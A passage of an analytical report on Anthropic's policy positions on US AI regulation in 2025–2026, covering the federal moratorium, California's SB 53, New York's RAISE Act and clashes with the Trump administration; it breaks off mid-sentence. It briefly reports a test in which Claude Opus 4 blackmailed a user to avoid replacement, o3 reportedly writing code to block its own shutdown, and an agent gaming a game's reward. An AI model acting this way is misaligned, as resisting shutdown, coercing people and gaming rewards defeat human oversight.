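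Anthropic was closer to the industry's position than it appears from the table. It belonged to TechNet, a trade group that had asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. That request was narrower than the moratorium in the House bill, which covered every kind of state AI law and would have lasted ten years whether or not Congress set standards.

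### Amodei's essay of 5 June 2025

On 30 May, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic had been privately lobbying members of Congress to vote against the moratorium, and that this had irritated White House officials. Albergotti relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. Six days later, Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium in an essay in The New York Times.

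Amodei began with a test of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's newest model at the time. As The Hill recounted in *Anthropic CEO*, a user told the model that a newer one would soon replace it. The model had access to the user's emails, which revealed an affair, and it threatened to forward them to his wife unless he dropped the plan. Amodei compared such tests to wind tunnel tests of aeroplanes, in which engineers deliberately create extreme conditions to find faults early. He also gave examples from competitors, according to *In 10 years, all bets are off* (Edwards, 2025). Outside researchers had reported that OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to prevent its own shutdown, and Google had reported that its Gemini model was getting close to being able to help people carry out cyberattacks.

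Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the blackmail test "very contrived" in Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*. That is a fair description, and Amodei partly conceded it by comparing the test to a wind tunnel. But Amodei was using the test to argue for disclosure, and it works reasonably well for that purpose. The public knew about the result only because Anthropic chose to publish it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published safety policies voluntarily. Amodei wrote that "we don't rely on hope in other vital sectors" and argued that companies' incentives to be open might change as their models advanced.

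He also believed that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". A legislature that gave up its powers in 2025 would not know what it might later need them for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the speed of AI development. Speaking about preemption that month, he said that technology could overtake a detailed rulemaking process that took years. This is an argument against slow, rigid rules at any level of government, but it does not explain why states should be unable to respond for a decade.

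Amodei then argued that, without a plan for federal action, a moratorium would be "the worst of both worlds", with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". This assumes that Congress would not soon pass a good law. If it had done so within a year, the moratorium would have done little damage. But the moratorium would have made such a law less likely, because the companies would already have had relief from state rules and no reason to accept federal duties in exchange. Even Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the moratorium's main supporters in the House, had said in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

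Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard instead of the moratorium. Developers of the most capable models would have to adopt policies for testing them and publish those policies on their websites, along with their plans for reducing the risks. They would also have to disclose what they had done, based on the test results, to make a model safe before release. Amodei said this would write existing practice at the leading companies into law and would give Congress the information to decide whether it needed to do more.

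### What the essay conceded

Amodei called the motives behind the moratorium "understandable" and wrote that he was "sympathetic" to concerns that inconsistent state laws could burden companies or weaken the country against China. He also praised Trump for limiting chip exports to China and supporting the building of AI infrastructure.

Amodei accepted that a national transparency standard, once it existed, could preempt state laws. Until Congress acted, he wanted states to pass laws "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome". So he objected to blocking state laws before a federal law was in place, not to the loss of state power as such. He also asked for fairly little in return for preemption, and did not make it conditional on outside audits, enforcement before harm occurs, or blocking power.

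Critics on the left noticed this within days. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (2025), Brennan, Kak and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed his opposition to the moratorium. But they warned that a federal law that required only disclosure and barred states from going further could be as harmful as no regulation. They pointed to facial recognition, where companies facing calls for a ban had switched to supporting milder rules. Washington State then passed a Microsoft-backed law that made audits optional and did not stop the police from using the technology.

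Libertarian critics thought Amodei underestimated the problems state laws could cause. Chilson said the leading state proposals already included audits, liability and even criminal penalties, so the choice was between a federal law limited to transparency and much more intrusive state laws. Mittelsteadt favoured a national transparency law but thought fifty different state versions could make models harder to understand. Reason magazine also accused Amodei of trying to shut out competitors.

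Both sets of critics had identified the same weakness. Amodei could ask states to limit themselves to transparency but could not make them, and many of the laws that worried start-ups did not concern frontier models. A standard for the largest developers would have done little for a small company worried about Colorado's rules on hiring and lending. If it had also superseded those rules, Coloradans would have lost protection against discrimination and received documents about catastrophic risk instead.

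### Broadband money and the 99 to 1 vote

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Byrd rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills. A plain ban on enforcing state laws would probably have broken that rule, as the law firm Covington's blog explained in *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

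Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. The government was already paying states $42.45 billion to extend internet access through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. The Senate version added $500 million and required states to comply with the moratorium, now called a "temporary pause", to qualify for funding. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, accepted this.

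Senators then argued about how much money was at stake. Cruz said that the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Cantwell replied that the draft let the federal government take back money it had already promised and reissue it with the condition attached. Under that reading, Utah, which had passed laws on AI disclosure, could have lost access to $317 million without asking for new funds. The parliamentarian reopened her review and insisted that the text limit the condition to the new money, as Axios reported in *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). According to Obsolete, a state that accepted any of the new money would still put its share of the larger fund at risk.

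By then the moratorium put much less pressure on the states most likely to regulate frontier developers. Montana and New York were due similar sums from the broadband programme, but the money equalled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and only 0.3 percent of New York's. New York could have turned down the new money and kept its AI laws. The pressure would have fallen mainly on poorer, rural and often Republican states, which were already less inclined to regulate AI.

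Many Republicans opposed the provision for their own reasons. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against the unauthorised use of musicians' voices. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia objected to "destroying federalism", and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, defended the state's child safety laws. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed it, according to Inside Privacy, another Covington blog. Blackburn agreed with Cruz to shorten the pause to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, judged that this wording might not protect the intended laws.

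The deal collapsed during the night of voting that began on 30 June. Blackburn joined Cantwell and two other senators in an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, Reuters reported in *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once it was clearly going to fail. Amodei's essay probably had little to do with the result, because the Republicans whose votes were in doubt talked much more about federalism, children and musicians than about frontier models.

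Anthropic later played down its part in the fight. After White House adviser David Sacks and others attacked the company that autumn, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that it had "respectfully disagreed with a single proposed amendment", as many other organisations had. He said Anthropic had long held that "a uniform federal approach is preferable to a patchwork of state laws". He answered the argument about China by saying that a state law covering only the largest companies was a much smaller threat to American leadership than selling China advanced chips that it could not make itself.

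### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again within five months. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, by 17 November 2025 they were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill, and Trump endorsed the idea online the next day. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025) described the measure as another ten-year block. The attempt failed because other Republicans again objected. On 2 December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said supporters were "looking at other places" for the measure.

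Anthropic's response to this attempt is less clear than its opposition to the first. In its most recent general statement, in October, Anthropic supported a single federal standard but criticised the earlier moratorium for offering no federal alternative. On that basis, it would have found another ban without federal rules unacceptable, but it might have supported a defence bill with a real transparency standard.

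Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump relied on lawsuits and money. He told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). To win, the task force would have to persuade judges that the Constitution or existing federal law ruled out the state law.

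The order's financial measures resembled Cruz's. It provided for conditions on states' eligibility for broadband money and told federal agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants from states whose AI laws conflicted with Trump's goals, according to Bloomberg Law. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law might override state requirements for AI output. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) linked the order directly to the failure of the defence bill.

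*President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, predicted that the order would have limited practical effect in the short and medium term, and advised companies to assume that states would go on passing and enforcing AI laws. In line with that advice, Anthropic published its plan for complying with California's SB 53 eight days after Trump signed the order. The order had left SB 53 in force, so publishing the plan was as much ordinary legal caution as a statement of policy.

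### The White House's recommendations of March 2026

The order also directed Trump's advisers to work with Congress on a national framework that would preempt state laws. The White House published its recommendations, *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 20 March. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but to let states keep their traditional police powers and control over zoning and their own procurement, according to an *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) from that month.

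The White House went further on frontier models, saying that states should not regulate AI development because it was "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affected foreign policy and national security. This would have displaced laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the administration also asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability and not to create a new rulemaking agency.

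The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that welcomed the recommendations, said the fight over the failed moratorium had produced a consensus against preemption without a national framework. Amodei had argued for much the same principle in June 2025. But the consensus did not settle what a framework had to contain. The White House wanted national security agencies to have the expertise to understand frontier models and to plan for their dangers, partly by consulting the companies that built them. Amodei's standard would instead have placed duties on the developers.

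Anthropic's immediate reaction to the recommendations is unclear, but it did not accept their approach to state laws. It kept supporting state legislation that spring, including an Illinois bill that required outside audits. By June it was asking Congress to leave state rules in place unless Congress passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks. This was a stricter condition for preemption than the transparency standard Amodei had named a year earlier.

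## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, 2025

Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation* on 31 October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The company urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". When that period ended at the end of April 2026, SB 53 was in force in California and New York had enacted the RAISE Act, but Congress had passed no law on frontier safety.

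### Anthropic's proposals and Newsom's working group

Anthropic based its deadline on how quickly models were improving. On one test of real software problems, the best score had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent in a year. In 2023 the company had warned that models might pose real risks in hacking and weapons within two or three years, and it now thought those risks were substantially closer. It conceded that models still gave a would-be weapons maker only a little more help than existing software and the internet.

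In its October post, Anthropic said that a law should require developers to publish safety frameworks and test results, and that there should be a way to check their accuracy. It wanted the rules to be simple and narrow. As in Amodei's letter to Newsom, it also wanted the law to give companies a reason to make their frameworks effective. A regulator might, for example, list the threats that every framework must address or set standards for its contents. Anthropic did not choose between the possible incentives, but some went further than its July 2024 letter, in which it had opposed letting the state prescribe what a framework contained. It still preferred a federal law, which could preempt state laws, and saw the states as a "backstop".

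Newsom had asked three experts for advice: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would disclose more about their models and safety practices and outsiders could check those disclosures. It therefore called for whistleblower protections, legal safe harbours for independent evaluators and a system for reporting incidents.

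Anthropic had welcomed the group's draft in March. Anthropic pointed out that no frontier developer was required to have a safety policy, "even one entirely of their choice", and thought governments could change this with a light touch.

On 7 July 2025, six days after the Senate rejected the moratorium, Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, a more detailed proposal for use at state, federal or international level. The proposal built on the transparency standard in Amodei's June essay and would also require large developers to certify that they were following their safety frameworks. Lying about this would be illegal, so existing whistleblower laws would protect an employee who exposed the lie. Anthropic suggested possible cutoffs for large developers of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital.

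The July proposal was weaker than the October post in one respect. It allowed for minimum standards that could develop over time, but it included no regulator to judge a framework's quality and no liability for a poor one. It also did not require developers to report incidents. Anthropic presented the proposal as an interim step while researchers developed better standards and tests, which it thought could take "months to years".

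### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or begins to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The law places heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with affiliated companies exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

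The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
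- escape the control of its developer or user.

Legislators excluded harm from information already public in similar form and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

This definition is narrow enough to exclude the power grid attack considered earlier, in which criminals use a model's instructions to cause $600 million of damage. The damage is too small, and people directed the attack. SB 53 gives disaster victims no new right to damages, though it does not change their existing rights.

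A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the precautions the developer will then take, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change.

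When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk, the results of that assessment and the role of any independent evaluators. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Because a model can be dangerous before its release, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

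All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the law defines these narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A developer therefore need not report that a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model if the copy has not yet been used to hurt anyone. But if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody has been hurt.

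The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, even if the developer has broken no rule. Anthropic had asked for narrower protection in 2024. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to any employee who uses it.

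The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or ignores its own framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group. Smaller frontier developers don't face this penalty, even if they break the law by hiding an incident.

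SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to let developers meet an equally strict federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's. The law also preempts local rules on catastrophic risk adopted since the start of 2025.

The table compares SB 53 with SB 1047 as the legislature passed it in 2024.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue |
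| Damage threshold | $500 million | More than $1 billion |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban on release |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
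| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Fines before harm | Only for an imminent threat | Yes, for missing, misleading or ignored documents |

SB 53 is much less strict on almost every point, but the attorney general can fine a developer that ignores its own framework without waiting for harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic had wanted this kind of pre-harm enforcement in July 2024.

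### Anthropic's endorsement and the bill's opponents

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, near the end of its passage. The Senate had approved an earlier version 37–0 in May. The legislature had since narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains. By 5 September it had removed independent audits, which were to begin in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules and made fewer incidents reportable.

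Anthropic therefore endorsed a bill that had already lost its strictest parts. It is unclear whether Anthropic had a role in those changes. The endorsement could still have influenced the final votes and the governor. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate approved the final version by 29 to 8 the next day.

Anthropic's main argument was that, without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". If every large developer had to disclose, none would lose ground to competitors by doing so. Anthropic also liked the exemptions for smaller companies and the choice of disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it said had "plagued" SB 1047. This was a harsher view of SB 1047 than it had given the previous October, when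 it said it had been positive about the bill overall.

Anthropic asked for three improvements but did not make its support conditional on them. It worried that a threshold based only on computing power might miss some dangerous models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and precautions, and regulators to be able to update the rules.

These requests came oddly late, since legislators had just amended the bill to take out some of what Anthropic was asking for. The amendments had simplified the disclosures and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered, leaving the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature instead. Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore the audits, even though the working group had stressed independent evaluation and Anthropic praised the group's "trust but verify" approach. In its letter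 to the committee, as the committee reprinted it, Anthropic left out the three improvements and said only that no major legislation was perfect.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters, which also included labour unions, children's groups and AI safety organisations. The registered opponents were mostly business groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless it was amended further. Anthropic had been a member of TechNet, a trade group, earlier that year.

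These three groups argued that danger depends on the model, not the size of its developer. They cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a powerful model, and quoted the working group's own caution against thresholds based on developer size. This was a reasonable criticism of the $500 million threshold. Anthropic's suggestion of about $100 million would have covered more companies, but still not every developer of a dangerous model.

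The groups' other requests would mostly have weakened the law. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents, and no duty to justify redactions. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for a "possible paperwork error", but $1 million is the maximum, and the law ties the penalty to the severity of the violation.

### New York's RAISE Act

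New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025, before SB 53 reached its final form. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, passed the Senate 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. It would have banned the release of unsafe models, required incident reports within 72 hours and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

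Anthropic took no official position that month, but its co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill on X. He found key definitions too broad or unclear and the reporting deadline too short. He was also unsure whether developers would get a chance to correct their plans before the state acted. He warned that the bill could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies", as Transformer reported in *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Gounardes replied that this "misses the mark", because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*.

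Gounardes had the stronger argument. The bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing power to train models. A start-up with little revenue but rich investors might have spent that much, but it would hardly have been small in the ordinary sense. Clark's doubts about the definitions and the right to correct mistakes were more reasonable. They also resembled the objections business groups made that September to SB 53, which Anthropic supported.

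Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. City & State reported in *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) that legislators negotiated some of their provisions back in. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which also applies when a developer reasonably believes one has occurred. Developers must explain in detail how they will "handle" risks, not just how they "approach" them. A new state office will oversee the law.

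The legislators gave up the ban on releasing unsafe models and agreed to define covered companies by revenue instead of computing costs. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would make these changes, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027 and give the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Anthropic had wanted a power to update the rules in California, and New York's law came closer to providing one than SB 53 did.

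Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it. IAPP reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that both companies told The New York Times that similar legislation in two large states was good for policy. The bill had changed far more than Anthropic's general position, since Clark had already said in June that state laws should stick to transparency. The lower fines addressed part of his complaint. Anthropic accepted the 72-hour deadline, though it had opposed the same limit in SB 1047.

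Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The RAISE Act did go further than SB 53 on the reporting deadline and the state's powers, but under both laws a developer would still write its own safety framework.

### The limits of a self-written framework

On the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, its plan for complying with SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company said its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy might go beyond the law or differ from it. It also argued that SB 53 prevents developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as models improve or competition grows, and it again asked Congress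 for a national standard.

The attorney general can punish a developer for breaking its commitments but cannot make it adopt good ones. A developer that commits to testing a model on questions about biological weapons for six months and stops after five has broken the law, while one that commits to a single afternoon of tests and completes them has not. A cautious company therefore has a reason to promise less in the document that the state can enforce and to put its more ambitious goals elsewhere.

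Publicity counteracts this, because researchers, customers and journalists can compare the two plans. The maximum fine is so small for a large company that embarrassment may be the stronger deterrent. Frameworks also give legislators evidence about which precautions companies find practical, which matters if, as Anthropic argued in 2024, nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. But the state cannot order the second developer to run better tests, even if everyone agrees its plan is weak.

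In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ended the company's commitment to limit the risk from its models whatever its competitors did. It also dropped the company's promise, in place since 2023 according to GovAI, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI developer's safety promises were worth anything.

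SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks and did not prevent the change. The pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the company had kept separate from its compliance framework. The law's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk is broad enough to cover a voluntary policy, but openly changing a policy is not misleading.

Moving the pledge into the compliance framework would have made little difference, because Anthropic could still have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require a developer to wait before acting on a revised framework, so a company might change a rule, release a model that the old rule forbade, and publish the change afterwards. A court might hold the company to the version still on its website, but the statute is unclear on this.

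When Anthropic abandoned the pledge, it announced and explained the new version of its policy on the day that version took effect (Anthropic, 2026), sooner than SB 53 would have required. The revision also introduced Risk Reports, which made the company more open about its risks even as it reduced its commitments.

The episode undercuts part of Anthropic's case for SB 53. The company had warned that competition would push developers to weaken their safety programmes and had presented mandatory disclosure as a remedy. Five months after endorsing the bill, and after disclosure had become mandatory, it weakened its own commitment and cited competition as a reason. SB 53 made all large developers disclose their precautions, but a developer that took expensive ones could still fall behind one that didn't. A law would have to require some of the precautions themselves to remove that disadvantage.

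In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that transparency alone "does not guarantee robust policies". For most of 2025, it still asked for little more than transparency. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it concluded that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" and that governments needed to play a larger part.

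## The dispute with Trump administration officials, 2025 to 2026

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Sacks, a venture capitalist, wanted a single national policy instead of state AI laws.

### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

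*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) began as a talk at a conference in Berkeley, and Clark published it in his newsletter on 13 October 2025. He recalled being frightened as a child by shapes in his dark bedroom, then switching on the light and finding they were clothes on a chair. With AI, he wrote, people switch on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

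As evidence, Clark pointed out that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes acted as though it was aware of being a tool. AI systems were also starting to write useful parts of their successors' software, though Clark said they were not yet improving themselves. He also described an experiment that he and Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly, setting itself on fire to collect points, instead of finishing the race. Clark thought language models posed the same problem, because developers still could not specify exactly what they wanted.

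Clark made a modest policy request, urging the public to force AI companies to publish data on employment, on users' mental health and children's safety, and on AI systems whose goals diverge from people's intentions. He expected "some crisis" and wanted transparency rules in place before it came. He also said that a public crisis makes it easier for policymakers to justify more ambitious measures, a remark that a suspicious reader could take as describing a strategy.

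In a post on X the next day, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, blamed an "AI safety industrial complex". He accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

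Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress was slow. He compared transparency rules to food and medicine labels, and said they could help the industry avoid the kind of restrictive, reactive regulation that nuclear power had received.

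After a Bloomberg columnist wrote that Anthropic's principles had made it a White House target, Sacks replied that the government had recently approved Claude for use by federal agencies. He said Anthropic's own strategy was "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025).

Reid Hoffman, a technology investor and Democratic donor, defended Anthropic on 20 October as "one of the good guys". His firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. Sacks replied by calling Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed the reply. According to Newsio (2025), Sacks added that the "real issue" was Anthropic's wish to "backdoor Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states such as California.

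### Amodei's statement of 21 October

Amodei responded the next day without naming Sacks. He listed the ways in which Anthropic worked with the administration or supported its policies:

- Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and his efforts to expand energy supply;
- it had joined a White House pledge on healthcare uses of AI and attended an event on AI education;
- it had a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, and offered Claude to federal agencies for $1;
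- its advisory council included former senior officials from the first Trump administration.

In its earlier response to the Action Plan, Anthropic had particularly welcomed faster permits for data centres and power, wider federal use of AI, and stronger safety testing. It had also called for strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development, which it thought the plan still lacked. Amodei's list of agreements with the administration was accurate, but his statement repeated both requests, and real differences remained over chips and state laws.

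Amodei answered the charge of harming start-ups by pointing to SB 53's revenue threshold and saying that Anthropic had proposed an early version of it. He added that hurting start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. The second argument is weaker, because a company can profit from start-ups that buy its models and still benefit from rules that hold back start-ups that would compete with it.

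Amodei also answered the charge of political bias, citing a Manhattan Institute study that found an earlier Claude model less biased than most competitors' models. He conceded that no model was perfectly balanced. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* said he never explicitly explained why a chief executive needed to state such obvious positions. According to Axios, he had changed none of the company's positions but was under pressure to limit the damage.

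### How well Sacks's claims hold up

One of Sacks's claims, that Anthropic exaggerated the risks, was hard to test in October 2025 because nobody could check Clark's predictions yet. Clark's description of AI as a "creature" went well beyond his evidence. But the 2016 boat experiment makes it less likely that he invented the fear for commercial reasons, since he and Amodei were worrying about this problem more than four years before they helped found Anthropic.

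The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the state bills is wrong. Most of the AI laws that states passed in 2024 dealt with narrow uses of AI and had little to do with Anthropic's proposals on catastrophic risk. Even among the frontier bills, Anthropic played a secondary part:

| Bill | Who introduced it | Anthropic's part by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Senator Wiener, with three advocacy groups as sponsors | Sought weaker enforcement, then gave cautious approval |
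| SB 53, California | Senator Wiener | Proposed an early version of the revenue exemption; endorsed the bill in its last week before the legislature |
| RAISE Act, New York | Senator Gounardes and Assembly Member Bores | No official position; Clark criticised the bill |

Anthropic had therefore endorsed only one of the three bills by the time Sacks wrote. He would have been right to say that the company influenced them. Its safety policy was a model for the frameworks they required, and it had lobbied against the moratorium, which would have stopped states from enforcing the two later bills. Anthropic later became more active, supporting the final RAISE Act and bills in other states.

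Krishnan's version fits the facts better, because advocacy groups had sponsored SB 1047 and a California law applies to most of the leading companies. But "sneak" is an unfair description of bills that the legislature debated in public for months.

Sacks's claim about start-ups is also weak when applied to SB 53, the law that Anthropic endorsed, because it places few duties on companies below its revenue threshold. Start-ups had better reason to worry about laws on everyday uses of AI, but Sacks gave no evidence in his post that Anthropic was behind those laws. "Woke AI" was a poor description of SB 53 too, since the law does not regulate the political content of a model's answers.

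Sacks had stronger evidence for his claims about Anthropic's politics. Amodei had endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024 and compared Trump to a "feudal warlord", according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news. Kahn (2026) added in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* that Anthropic had hired several of President Biden's AI officials. It had also withdrawn its legal work from two firms that settled with Trump. But the White House had kept its distance from Anthropic too, leaving Amodei out of a dinner for technology leaders in September 2025. A company seeking regulatory capture in Washington would also normally try to befriend the officials who write the rules, rather than openly disagree with them. Sacks's theory makes sense only if Anthropic was trying to get the rules it wanted from the states instead.

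### The Pentagon dispute

In January 2026, a more damaging conflict began over military use of Claude. Anthropic had already refused some federal law enforcement requests, including for domestic surveillance, according to a Semafor report cited in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

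Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a court's account of how the dispute unfolded. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

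Hegseth made the designation under two different laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and Trump banned the company's products across the government. Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results:

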